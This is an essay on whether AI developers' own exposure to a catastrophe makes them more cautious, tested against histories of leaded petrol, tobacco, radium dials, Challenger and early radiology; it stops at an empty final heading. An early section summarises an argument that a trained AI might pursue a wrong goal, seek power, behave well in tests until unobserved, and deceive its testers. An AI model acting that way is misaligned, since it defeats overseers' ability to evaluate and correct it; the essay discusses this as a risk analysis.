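# Whether Developers Who Share Catastrophic Exposure Exercise More Restraint: Historical Evidence

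## The claim that AI developers will be careful because they would die too

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and some researchers think a future system could kill everyone. Others in the field find the scale of that danger reassuring, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the engineers and executives who caused it. They therefore expect AI developers to take far more care than the makers of cigarettes or leaded petrol, whose products endangered other people. History is relevant to this claim because people have often worked on things that could kill them, including radium, new aircraft, live viruses, rockets and the first atomic bomb.

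Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In training, a computer adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the system does well on examples and tasks that engineers have chosen. The engineers do not write the system's behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably predict from the weights what it will do in new situations.

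The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worked through the argument for fearing extinction from AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Companies and states will want systems that plan and act on their own. Training selects for good performance, which doesn't determine what goal the system learns. A program trained to leave mazes whose exits all carry a green arrow may have learned to look for green arrows rather than exits. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal might seek power, and might behave well in tests until it could get away with behaving badly. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the argument ends with the permanent disempowerment of humanity, of which extinction is the worst form. Many experts reject at least one step of the argument. The question here is whether, if the danger is real, the developers'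 own stake in it would make them careful.

### Who makes the claim, and how

The claim's best-known proponent is Rohin Shah, who was a doctoral student at Berkeley when the research group AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019. He estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so researchers would see failures early and fix them properly, whereas a pessimist expects them to patch the symptom and release the system again. He expected the institutions that build AI to take this care because they have as much to lose from extinction as anyone (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019).

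Shah also rejected the common comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power gains something from being able to hurt its rival, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the country that caused it. When the interviewers asked about competition, he said he would be a bit worried if the United States and China both thought that the first to build human-level AI "wins the universe". He would still expect significantly less risky behaviour, because extinction is worse than losing.

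Some related claims rely on developers' good sense rather than their fear of dying. Fortune (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said at a Paris press event, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a reply published by Why Evolution Is True (2019), argued that nobody would ever implement a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, precisely because it might wreak havoc. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), comes closer to the claim. It lists, as a counterargument to its own thesis, the idea that small catastrophes will come before large ones and that "no one wants to die". People on internet forums apply the point to particular executives, arguing that these men have families, that no hoarded fortune would save them, and that the prospect of their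 own deaths would hold them to account better than any promise could.

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, extends the argument from developers to everyone. In an interview that PPC Land (2025) dates to June 5, 2025, he discussed "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he thought that if p(doom) were high, all of humanity would align to prevent it, which gave the risk "a self-modulating aspect". But people would respond this way only if they were alarmed, and confidence in that response gives them a reason not to be alarmed.

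The strongest form of the claim relies only on developers' self-interest. With most dangerous products, the seller keeps the money and somebody else gets hurt. Third Bit's *Regulation Works* (2026) recounts how cigarette companies, whose executives understood the health risks long before the public did, paid for research and advertising that made the evidence look unsettled, and how leaded-petrol producers later copied them. A cigarette executive could give up smoking and keep his salary, but an AI developer could not escape a machine that kills everyone. In the worst case, the usual conflict between profit and safety therefore disappears, because the developer would lose the profit too. Carlsmith, who does not share the optimists' conclusion, accepts this point. He writes that everyone who helps to create a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to keep it contained, whereas people who emit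 carbon suffer little from their own emissions, and only after a delay.

Developers do have reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them too. But an executive weighs a fortune against some chance of death, not certain death. She has to estimate that chance herself, and it may exist whatever she does.

Shah's view later shifted a little in this direction. In December 2025, when he was running the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that AI companies do care about safety but that outsiders do better to model them as "apathetic". A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and following instructions, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with others. So the company manages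 only a few safety improvements at a time. He did not retract his earlier view, and he added that Google DeepMind will not launch a model that does badly enough on tests for present-day harms. But he described busy people with many requirements to meet, and did not mention fear for their own lives.

### Exposure, restraint and four conditions

Own exposure is the harm a decision-maker would personally suffer if a project went wrong. Test pilots have it, and so do chemists who breathe the fumes from their own experiments. Shared catastrophic exposure is the special case in which a failure would kill the developers along with everyone else.

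In increasing order of restraint, developers can investigate a danger, add precautions, delay the work or abandon it. Proponents of the claim expect different degrees of restraint. LeCun's remark describes abandonment, while Shah's early argument requires only that researchers investigate failures and repair them. A historian who counts only abandoned projects would miss the lesser forms of restraint. But treating every precaution as proof of care may lead a historian to overlook that the work was still unsafe.

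A rough inequality shows where own exposure can fail to produce any restraint at all. Let $L$ be how bad the catastrophe would be for the decision-maker personally, $G$ what she expects to lose by stopping, and $\Delta p$ the amount by which, as she sees it, stopping would lower the probability of the catastrophe. A purely self-interested person stops only when

$$\Delta p \times L > G$$

For milder forms of restraint, $G$ shrinks to what the developer gives up by taking a precaution or delaying, and $\Delta p$ shrinks to the risk that step removes. Four conditions must hold for the left side to be larger.

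The argument depends on *incidence*, meaning that the danger must fall on the people who decide. A landlord who puts off servicing the boiler in a flat he lets to strangers has no fear for his own safety to make him hurry. A sudden extinction would meet this condition completely, but slower harms may not. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), points out that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it, when the people who made them have already enjoyed the benefits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similarly slow process, in which companies resist regulation for the sake of future profits and states compete for economic and strategic advantage, without anyone taking a step that looks suicidal.

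For shared danger to restrain developers, they must recognise it and think it applies to them. Drivers who know that alcohol slows their reactions still drive home after three drinks because they feel fine. Carlsmith lists several things a developer's beliefs would depend on, including the effort spent on gathering evidence, the quality of the tests, and whether the AI system deceives its testers, which has no parallel in drunk driving. Beliefs can also be motivated, meaning that a person holds them partly because the alternative would be painful or damaging to their interests. Someone whose career rests on a project has a strong motive not to believe that it may kill her family.

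For shared danger to make developers careful, it must count for more with them than the expected gain. A motorcyclist may know the accident figures exactly and ride anyway because he loves it. In Grace's AI example, a person must choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to call the project off. She thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this model threatens humanity, and she values humanity's future a great deal, though less than ten times as much as her career. The expected loss is therefore less than a tenth of a career, so she deploys. She would try to call the project off only if she valued humanity's future at more than a hundred careers. Many people would say they value at least their own lives and their children's that highly, and at a 10 percent risk the threshold falls to ten careers. The example shows that developers' own exposure can fail to restrain them, but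 not how often it does. Carlsmith notes that people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, national strength, an ideology, and even scientific discovery.

Shared exposure gives developers a reason to stop only if stopping would lower the danger they face. A driver who dislikes his city's smog gains nothing measurable by leaving his own car at home. The term $\Delta p$ is the counterfactual risk, the part of the total risk that would disappear if this one developer stopped. It may be close to zero if a rival would build the same system a few months later. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a mathematical model of such a race, which Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. Each competitor chooses its level of safety, more safety slows development, and a disaster leaves every competitor with nothing. Although all competitors are fully and equally exposed,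 under some conditions they still race to the bottom on safety.

When all four conditions hold, self-preservation works so well that it goes unnoticed. Carlsmith remarks that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, people would not fly. Passengers would be the ones to die, they would see the wreckage, few trips are worth the risk, and staying on the ground removes the danger entirely. The optimists' intuition comes from the many cases like this. Whether it carries over to AI depends on whether the four conditions hold there, and historically they have often not all held together.

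### What historical cases can show

Shah told AI Impacts that case studies of how people had handled new technologies could change his mind about whether AI researchers would deal with problems as they arose. Such case studies are reasonable to ask for, but they have serious limits.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the objection that "if everyone dies, they die too" partly with historical examples of inventors and scientists who harmed themselves. These include Max Valier, who was killed in 1930 when his experimental rocket engine exploded; Isaac Newton, whom it describes as poisoned by the mercury he used in alchemy; and Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol. It concludes that such self-harm is not all that rare. But the examples cannot show how rare it is without a count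 of the people who handled similar dangers carefully or gave up the work, and abandoned projects are less likely to be recorded. At least one example is also doubtful. The supplement includes Ronald Fisher, a statistician and smoker who disputed that cigarettes cause lung cancer and who died of colon cancer, which it says is 39 percent more common in long-term smokers. If smoking causes all of that excess, it accounts for a little over a quarter of colon cancers among those smokers, so something else probably caused Fisher's.

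Such a list can refute a universal claim, and Valier's case alone disproves the claim that people never continue work that may kill them. But the optimists need only the weaker claim that exposure makes people more careful than they would otherwise be. Testing it requires a comparison group of similar people who made similar decisions without bearing the risk, and most historical cases have none. A laboratory in which several researchers caught the disease they studied may still have been more careful than it would have been if only the cleaners had been at risk.

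Nobody would survive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so history contains only threats to all of humanity that did not happen. A long run of survival is consistent with the people in charge being careful, with their being lucky, and with the danger never having been real. Documents can show how they reasoned and what they checked, but not how often people who reasoned that way would have been wrong.

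Most of the available cases involve private or local danger, to one pilot or one laboratory, so the careful ones are weak evidence that an AI company would be careful. A pilot who refuses to take off removes all of his own risk. The effect condition therefore holds for him almost perfectly, but it may not hold for an AI company with rivals. He also learns from his colleagues' crashes, whereas Carlsmith stresses that with a sufficiently dangerous AI there is much less room for error. Cases of recklessness are stronger evidence, because someone who ignores a danger he could end by walking away shows that belief or weight can fail even in easy circumstances. They are still imperfect evidence, because a man may accept a risk for himself that he would never accept for his children, and because a danger to everyone gives employees, governments and the public a reason to intervene that they never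 had with a lone pilot.

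## Who carried the risk: lead, tobacco, radium dials and the Space Shuttle

The contrast between AI developers and the makers of leaded petrol or cigarettes is less clear than it seems. The man who developed leaded petrol gave himself lead poisoning, and some defenders of cigarettes smoked them. Risk also varies within a firm, so a company can look exposed from outside while the people who run it are fairly safe.

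### Midgley and the lead plants

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead would stop a gallon of petrol from "knocking", a fault in the way fuel burns that limits an engine's power. Thomas Midgley led the work under Charles Kettering, the company's head of research. Concentrated tetraethyl lead is an oily liquid that passes through the skin and gives off a poisonous vapour. Motorists would get it diluted about a thousand times, so the people who made it faced a much stronger poison.

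Midgley was one of them. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) draws on General Motors files that historians could not see until 1991. In July 1922 Midgley and Kettering were showing visitors from Du Pont how to make the additive when the mixture boiled out of control and everyone had to run. In another accident that year, fragments of lead lodged in Midgley's eyes. By the winter he and three colleagues had digestive trouble, low blood pressure and low body temperature. In January 1923 he turned down speaking invitations because his lungs were affected and he needed to stop work and get fresh air. He went to Miami to recover.

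His illness seems to have barely changed his opinion. In December 1922 he warned a chemist at Cornell that some of his staff might get painter's colic, a form of lead poisoning, and added that this was "nothing to worry about as several of our boys have it". From Miami he wrote that leaded petrol could hardly poison the public, and complained about "fanatical health cranks". In March 1923 he told Kettering that they could expect to treat at least a fifth of the petrol sold in the country, grossing three cents a gallon. Kovarik puts the total at $60 million a year.

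The letters show that Midgley knew the concentrate was poisonous but thought that the poisoning was usually mild and that the diluted product was harmless. This is a narrower charge than the one in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, which lists him among the people who deluded themselves that something dangerous was safe. He had been ill himself, and his recovery may have reassured him. He suggested adding something smelly or irritating to leaded petrol to stop people cleaning with it. He also privately advised Navy fliers who were planning to cross the Pacific not to use it, because it still damaged spark plugs and valves.

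In October 1924 workers at a new Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died. Midgley met reporters in New York on October 30. He poured a clear liquid over his hands, held a bottle of it under his nose for more than a minute, and blamed the deaths on workers who had ignored instructions. He admitted that two men had died in Dayton, Ohio, where General Motors had its laboratories, and that doctors had kept more than fifty others there under observation, but he did not say that he had been ill himself.

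Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, suspects that the liquid Midgley rinsed his hands in was glycerine, because Midgley had earlier told chemists that dipping a finger in the additive caused insomnia and loss of appetite. Even with the real additive, one quick rinse would probably have done him limited harm. In May 1924 a Standard Oil employee washed his hands in it while doctors watched. His systolic blood pressure fell from 140 to 120 within ten minutes and was back at 140 an hour later. Midgley repeated his demonstration in Dayton in May 1925 with what the reporter took to be pure tetraethyl lead. According to The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925), he said that he was "not taking any chance whatever". If that was true, he accepted one small dose to protect a valuable product, while the men in the plants worked with the additive all day.

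The companies knew how different those doses were. In August 1924, two months before Bayway, a committee of doctors representing General Motors, Du Pont and Standard Oil reported that laboratory chemists had mostly escaped poisoning because they handled small amounts and were used to dangerous substances (Tetraethyl Lead Committee, 1924). In the General Motors blending room at Dayton, 28 of the 36 men hired before July had fallen ill, and the others had stayed only a few days. About 160 people at Du Pont's New Jersey plant had needed treatment in seven months. Four men had died. The committee, chaired by Standard Oil's consulting physician, blamed inexperience and hurried construction, and called any repetition "inexcusable".

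Standard Oil built the Bayway plant that summer in less than three months. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* describes workers there opening the reaction vessel by hand and pushing steaming lead waste through a grate in the floor with shovels and boots. Du Pont's engineers visited in September and were shocked, but Standard Oil ignored their warnings. Kettering and Midgley had asked Du Pont to use the same process to speed up production, but W. F. Harrington of Du Pont refused because he thought it too dangerous. He designed an enclosed system instead, which did not open until January 1925.

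Harrington's refusal is the best evidence in this story that shared exposure encourages restraint. He had been in the room in Dayton when the mixture boiled over, so he had some firsthand experience of the danger. But Du Pont had lost a worker in 1923 and poisoned many more, and either fact could explain his caution. The enclosed system was still not safe enough, and four men died in the new unit that winter.

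Kovarik's 1994 figures add up to 15 deaths at the three sites, while those in Kovarik (2005), *Ethyl*, add up to at least 19. The workers knew of the danger. At Bayway, colleagues held mock funerals for men who volunteered for the better-paid lead jobs, and men at Du Pont called their plant the "House of Butterflies" after the insects they hallucinated. They could refuse the job but had no power to redesign the vessel. Kettering said that the Dayton men had thrown the liquid at each other and thought it cowardly to be careful.

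The deaths led to some restraint. General Motors closed the Dayton bottling line, where two men had died, and the staff were reportedly close to giving up on tetraethyl lead altogether. Higher up, Irénée du Pont, president of Du Pont, read the medical committee's report and said its severity did not disturb him. The companies suspended sales in May 1925, after newspapers and several governments took up the matter. In January 1926 Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, told the Surgeon General that there were no good grounds for a ban if the government regulated the product. They warned that longer use might reveal chronic harm and asked for the investigation to continue. Sales resumed, and by the 1930s most American petrol contained lead.

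The executives and their children then breathed the same exhaust as everybody else. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that people carried over 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. So incidence held, loosely, for the makers. The effect condition held too, because a few companies controlled the additive and could have withdrawn it. But the harm was slow and hard to see, and it was easy to believe there was none.

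### Tobacco makers who smoked

Some cigarette makers were also exposed to the risks of their product. R. J. Reynolds Jr., a son of the founder of the company that makes Camels, smoked heavily and died of emphysema in 1964. He was an heir and did not run the firm, so his case is weak evidence of how exposed decision-makers behave. About half of American men smoked in the 1950s, so one would expect to find smokers among executives in any industry. The important questions are whether tobacco executives smoked more or less than similar men in other industries, and whether those who smoked took the evidence any more seriously than those who did not. A few biographies can't answer them.

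Ronald Fisher, the most famous of the industry's defenders, smoked a pipe. In the late 1950s he advised British tobacco manufacturers while arguing that a shared gene might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He died in 1962 after an operation for colon cancer. Smoking is unlikely to have caused it, and even if it had, his death would show only that he was exposed, not what he believed or whether a non-smoker in his position would have argued differently.

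His smoking is slightly more informative than his death. A man who keeps smoking while telling others that the evidence is weak may well be sincere, but he may also be protecting a pleasure he does not want to give up. If so, his own exposure has made him less willing to see the danger. Richard Doll, who helped establish the link between smoking and lung cancer in Britain, gave up smoking when he saw his own results. Both men smoked and understood statistics, but they differed in what they were willing to conclude.

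### Radium dials

From 1917, young women in Orange, New Jersey, painted watch and instrument dials with luminous radium paint for the company that later became the United States Radium Corporation. The numbers were small, so the women repeatedly shaped the brush to a point with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time.

The company's chemists worked with lead screens, tongs and masks. They handled larger amounts of radium, and the screens protected them from its penetrating rays. The women handled tiny amounts without protection. But radium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body stores some of it in the bones, where it irradiates the surrounding tissue for years. Swallowing even a tiny amount could therefore do great damage.

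Mollie Maggia, one of the painters, died in September 1922 after her jaw disintegrated, and her doctors recorded the cause as syphilis. Grace Fryer and four other women, two of them Maggia's sisters, sued the company and settled in June 1928. Three of the five were dead by the end of 1933. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory later measured the radium in 2,383 exposed people, most of them dial painters, and found 64 cases of bone cancer, all among the 264 people with the highest doses.

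Sabin von Sochocky, the doctor who invented the paint and helped found the company, was exposed too, and radium had damaged his fingers. Fryer remembered that he once passed her bench and told her not to put the brush in her mouth because it would make her ill. Her supervisor told her not to worry, and the practice went on. Von Sochocky lost control of the company in 1921. He later helped the county medical examiner test the women for radium, and in November 1928 he died of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow.

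If Fryer remembered correctly, the inventor knew enough to warn one worker but did not change the instructions for all of them. His own exposure may have prompted the warning, but it did not lead him to act as an owner while he still could. The plant's chief chemist behaved similarly. Cecil Drinker of Harvard, whom the company hired in 1924 to investigate, found that the chemist had radium injuries on his hands and laughed off the idea of worse to come. The chemist died the following year. The chemists were better protected than the women, who had been given much less information and a much more dangerous method, but these men also underestimated what they were working with.

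### Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Nobody told the crew about the argument, so unlike the test pilots who had complained about the F-100 fighter's handling, they had no chance to object.

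The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its 1986 report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. When he asked three engineers and their manager about the main engines alone, the engineers said roughly 1 in 200 or 1 in 300, and the manager eventually said 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011.

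Neither the managers nor the engineers flew, yet the engineers' estimates were about right, so exposure can't explain the gap between the two groups. The engineers worked with the hardware and knew its faults, whereas managers had a launch schedule to keep and a programme to defend before Congress. A manager who had to fly might have listened harder to Thiokol's engineers the night before the launch, but he might also have flown willingly because he believed the risk was 1 in 100,000.

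Among other things, the commission recommended that NASA move more astronauts into management and give the crew a part in deciding whether the vehicle was fit to fly. This assumes that people who fly will use authority differently from people who do not, which is plausible, but the recommendation is not evidence for it.

### Four roles

In each of these cases, the power to decide, knowledge of the danger, exposure to it, and the ability to stop the work could belong to different people. Owners usually decided, engineers often knew the most, and operators received the largest doses. The public was sometimes exposed without being asked, as were the families who lived downwind of the first atomic test in New Mexico in 1945.

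A catastrophe that killed everyone would expose executives and engineers equally, but it would still leave the power to cancel a project with a chief executive who lacked the engineers' knowledge. An executive who thought the danger was as low as Challenger's managers did could be fully exposed and still see little reason to stop. AI harm that fell short of killing everyone could also fall mainly on people other than the developers, as the harm from tetraethyl lead did.

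| Case | Who decided | Who knew of the danger | Who was exposed | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetraethyl lead plants, 1923–25 | Executives of General Motors, Du Pont and Standard Oil | Executives, company doctors and engineers; workers in part | Plant workers heavily, Midgley and other chemists less | The executives; New Jersey officials, after the Bayway deaths |
| Leaded petrol on sale | The same companies | Public-health scientists suspected it; the companies disputed it | Everyone, including the executives | The companies and governments |
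| Cigarettes | Company executives | Executives, well before most of the public | Smokers, including some makers and defenders | The companies and governments; a smoker could stop only his own smoking |
| Radium dials | Owners and managers | Von Sochocky and the chemists in part; the women were told it was safe | Dial painters most; von Sochocky and the chief chemist too | Owners and managers |
| Challenger | NASA and Thiokol managers | Thiokol engineers; managers heard their objections | The crew of seven | NASA and Thiokol managers |

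## Early radiologists and radium researchers: slow harm and late precautions

Many of the first doctors to use X-rays owned the apparatus, chose the exposure and stood beside the tube, so they bore the risk themselves and could end their own exposure at any time by switching off the tube. Unlike the Challenger crew, they did not depend on a manager to pass on a warning. Whether they took care depended largely on whether they believed X-rays were dangerous, and that belief came slowly because the worst harm took years to appear.

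### Burns and their rival explanations

Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of December 1895. Many laboratories already owned the device that produced them, a glass tube pumped almost empty of air with a high voltage across it. In March 1896 a physicist at Vanderbilt University persuaded the dean of the medical school to sit for an X-ray of his skull, and three weeks later the dean's hair fell out. According to *Who was William Rollins and what can we learn?* (White, 2005), the people who recorded this treated it as a joke. By the end of 1897 there were reports of 69 skin injuries.

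Nobody could feel the rays, and the burn came days or weeks after the exposure. The electrical inventor Nikola Tesla blamed ozone or nitrous acid, which the apparatus could produce in the air around it. According to Lambert's *Radiation*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency book on ignored warnings, others blamed static electricity or unusually sensitive patients, and some denied that X-rays had any effect on the body. In December 1897 The Harvard Crimson reported that the physicist John Trowbridge had produced the same burn with electrical discharges alone. The electrical explanations were reasonable, since every burn had happened close to a high voltage, but they were also convenient, because a doctor who believed them could carry on using the rays.

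The American engineer Elihu Thomson tested the danger of X-rays on himself in 1896. For several days he held one finger of his left hand in the beam, for half an hour a day by White's account, until it became red, swollen and painful. He warned other users against overexposure, and on November 30 the New York Press reported his result under the headline "Danger Lies in the X Rays." But his finger had also been close to the electrical apparatus, so the experiment could not show whether the apparatus or the X-rays had burned it.

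William Rollins, a Boston dentist with a medical degree, separated the effects of X-rays from electrical effects. In 1901 he put two guinea pigs in earthed metal chambers, which kept out the electrical effects, and exposed them to X-rays for two hours. They died after 8 and 11 days. He then repeated the experiment, this time keeping two more guinea pigs in the same chambers without X-rays for comparison. The exposed animals died and the others lived. Rollins told operators to enclose the tube in a box that let out only a narrow beam, to wear protective glasses and to cover the parts of the patient they were not examining. He published nearly 200 papers in eight years, many of them on other aspects of the technology, and Lambert says that physicians often ignored his cautions. E. A. Codman's "No practical danger from the x-ray" appeared in the same volume of the Boston medical journal as Rollins's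 first guinea-pig paper.

Rollins never suffered a radiation injury, according to Brewminate's *The Chicago Physician Who Understood the Paradox of Radiation*. His experiments convinced him of the danger, while some people who had been burned repeatedly did not take it seriously. Wolfram Fuchs, who ran an X-ray business in Chicago, had been burned four times when he wrote about his injuries in December 1896. *Pandora's Box* (Lindell, 2019), a history by a Swedish radiation-protection physicist, quotes his advice to keep exposures short and the tube at least 12 inches from the body. The advice was sound, but Fuchs also called the damage insignificant beside the benefits and compared it to an ordinary burn. His burns had healed, which must have looked like evidence that he was right. He died in 1908, in his early forties, and White lists him among the pioneers whom radiation killed. C. Edmund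 Kells, a New Orleans dentist, accepted that X-rays could injure people but thought that he was immune. He lost three fingers, then the hand, then the arm, and took his own life in 1928.

### Edison stopped and Kassabian continued

Thomas Edison began working on X-rays in 1896. He developed a fluoroscope, a screen that glows where the rays strike it, showing a person's bones in motion, and he hoped to use the same glow in a new kind of electric lamp. His assistant Clarence Dally, a glass-blower, made the tubes and tested them by holding his own hand between the tube and the screen. When his left hand became red, swollen and painful, he switched to the right. The historian Adrian Thomas, in AuntMinnieEurope's *Was Clarence Dally a radiology martyr or victim?* (2019), describes severe changes in Dally's hands and face by 1900, when he was still working. While ill, he travelled to hospitals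 to install their X-ray machines, according to the New York Times' *C.M. Dally Dies A Martyr To Science* (1904).

Surgeons had removed the left arm of Edison's assistant Clarence Dally by 1902 and four fingers of his right hand by June 1903. That August, Edison told the New York World that he was afraid of X-rays and had stopped experimenting with them two years earlier, when he nearly lost his sight and Dally practically lost the use of both arms (*Edison Fears Hidden Perils of the X-Rays*, 1903). Edison had spent long hours with his left eye at the fluoroscope, and one day he found that it no longer focused properly. He said he warned Dally then, but Dally was too enthusiastic to stop and insisted on using the most powerful tubes. One of Dally's surgeons told the same reporter that he expected no further danger unless Dally went back to X-ray experiments. Dally died of cancer in October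 1904, aged 39.

Edison's case supports the claim that exposure restrains people fairly well. He was hurt, saw a close colleague hurt much worse, and gave up a line of work that fascinated him. But he also had a commercial reason to stop, since he told the reporter that the lamp would have killed anyone who used it continuously, which left him with no product to sell. Nor did he think that everyone should give up X-rays. Gaines (1903), in *Letter from William D Gaines to Thomas Alva Edison*, asked three days after the interview whether he now condemned them, and Edison noted on the letter that they were dangerous only to someone who worked with them constantly. He feared roughly the kind of exposure that he and Dally had experienced. His fear also came late, since Dally had first seen a surgeon about his hand in about 1896.

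Mihran Kassabian, who ran the X-ray laboratory at Philadelphia Hospital, had much more to give up. Mould (2017), in *Mihran Krikor Kassabian (1870–1910)*, reports that he examined more than 3,000 patients in 1899 and 1900. By April 1900 his left hand was inflamed, and the redness lasted about a month. That October he published the paper "X-ray as an irritant". He later said he would have stopped using the fluoroscope at about that time, but "they" would not let him. He may have meant the surgeons, who wanted quick diagnoses. He also admitted to giving every patient a preliminary look at the screen because it calmed them.

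Kassabian knew of the danger. His 1907 textbook includes a photograph of his own scarred hands and tells operators never to test the rays with their hands. Surgeons amputated some of his fingers in 1908, and he died in 1910, aged 40. According to Thomas, he played down his injuries in public because he feared for the reputation of radiology, and entered hospital for his first operation under a false name. The photograph suggests that he was willing to warn colleagues but did not want to alarm patients. By the end he surely believed in the danger, but his patients, his post and the standing of his field mattered more to him. Much of the damage may also have been done before he understood the danger, in which case stopping would have helped him less than it would have helped a beginner.

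Self-exposure could make therapists less careful with patients. The historian Jeffrey Womack, in *Radiation Evangelists* (2020), describes how doctors who worried about giving a patient an unknown dose often took the treatment themselves first. He calls this a kind of "gentleman's agreement" that excused the risk because both parties bore it. But a therapist who felt well the next day had learned almost nothing about the risk of cancer ten years later. Heber Robarts, the first president of the American Roentgen Ray Society, developed cancer from X-rays and took up radium hoping it would cure him. Womack thinks faith in the technology and hope of future breakthroughs made such men too comfortable with uncertainty.

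### The Curies and radium

Marie and Pierre Curie identified radium in 1898 and spent more than three years boiling, washing and crystallising uranium ore to obtain a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. They knew that radium could cause injury, although at least one newspaper described its glow as harmless. Pierre and Henri Becquerel, the discoverer of radioactivity, both burned their skin by carrying samples in their pockets. In 1901 Pierre also strapped a weak sample to his arm for ten hours and recorded the wound, which took weeks to heal.

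The Curies found the burn interesting and soon useful, since a substance that destroyed skin might also destroy tumours. Doctors began to treat cancers with radium. The experiment showed how quickly a strong dose damaged one patch of skin, but not what years of smaller doses would do to the blood. Pierre died in a street accident in 1906, before any slow illness could have shown him the effects of long exposure.

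Marie died in 1934, probably of aplastic anaemia, which had also killed the radium-paint maker Sabin von Sochocky. Doctors at the time blamed radium. When French officials opened her coffin in 1995, they found too little radium to explain her death and instead suspected her X-ray work for the army in the First World War. By the 1920s everyone in her laboratory must have known of the danger. Her daughter Ève wrote that Marie made her pupils use tongs and lead screens but scorned these precautions herself. She seems to have accepted that the danger was real for them but made an exception for herself, much as Kells did. Or she may have thought that at her age the harm was already done.

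### The rules of 1921 and 1928

Radiologists tried early on to protect themselves collectively. In 1898 the British Röntgen Society set up a committee on X-ray injuries, which sent users a long questionnaire, but the answers were confusing and little came of it. In August 1903 Pitkin asked Edison whether the reports about Dally were true (*Letter from John T Pitkin to Thomas Alva Edison*, 1903). He was preparing a talk to American X-ray workers on the dangers to operators and thought the facts might save "many of us" from serious injury. In 1913 the German Röntgen Society issued rules in which it warned that repeated irradiation had already killed radiologists, specified lead screens, and declared that assistants could refuse unsafe work without losing their jobs. Lindell thinks these rules would have completely prevented radiation injuries among staff if people had followed them.

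British radiologists called for "stringent rules" in June 1915. The army and navy took up the idea, but the effort seems to have lapsed under the pressure of the war, when military hospitals used X-rays heavily and often with untrained staff. In March 1921, Ironside Bruce, a well-known London radiologist, died of aplastic anaemia at 42. Newspapers, which had already been reporting the deaths of radiologists, now questioned whether X-ray tubes had enough shielding. The Röntgen Society complained about the "lurid" press coverage, but on March 29 its president, Robert Knox, wrote to The Times to propose an investigation. In July, the new British X-ray and Radium Protection Committee issued its first recommendations, which included a seven-hour limit on the working day for X-ray workers, a month's annual holiday and detailed standards for shielding.

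The committee worked that fast partly because radiologists had discussed the technical measures for years. The death of a prominent colleague and the public attention it drew were new. BIR's *The advent of radiation protection through WWI radiology martyrs* (2014), a post on the British Institute of Radiology's blog, credits the outcry over Bruce with prompting action. Radiologists supplied the expertise, and Knox was one himself, but 25 years of injuries in the profession had not produced lasting national rules. It is hard to say whether the profession would have acted in 1921 without the newspapers.

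The Second International Congress of Radiology, held in Stockholm in 1928, set up the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, the forerunner of the body that recommends radiation limits today. Lindell says the pressure to organise internationally came mostly from the need for a common way to measure doses and compare treatments between countries, rather than from fear. Enforcing a safety limit also required an agreed unit, and radiologists adopted one, the roentgen, the same year.

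The early limits were still very high. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed that a worker could tolerate, each month, one hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin. Lambert very roughly estimates this at 700 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year, 35 times today's limit of 20 for workers. Radiologists knew by then that a burned hand could turn cancerous, but they assumed that a dose too small to cause visible injury did no harm. An expert meeting in Canada concluded only in 1949 that any dose might carry some risk.

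The precautions of the 1920s eliminated radiologists' burns, but it took much longer for anyone to realise that smaller doses could cause cancer, the smoking researcher Richard Doll said in a lecture published as *Mortality of British radiologists* (2005). The disappearance of the burns made it easier to believe that the work was now safe. This history bears on Rohin Shah's argument that AI researchers will see failures early and fix them properly, because the radiologists fixed the harm they could see while a slower one went unrecognised.

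### What the death rates can show

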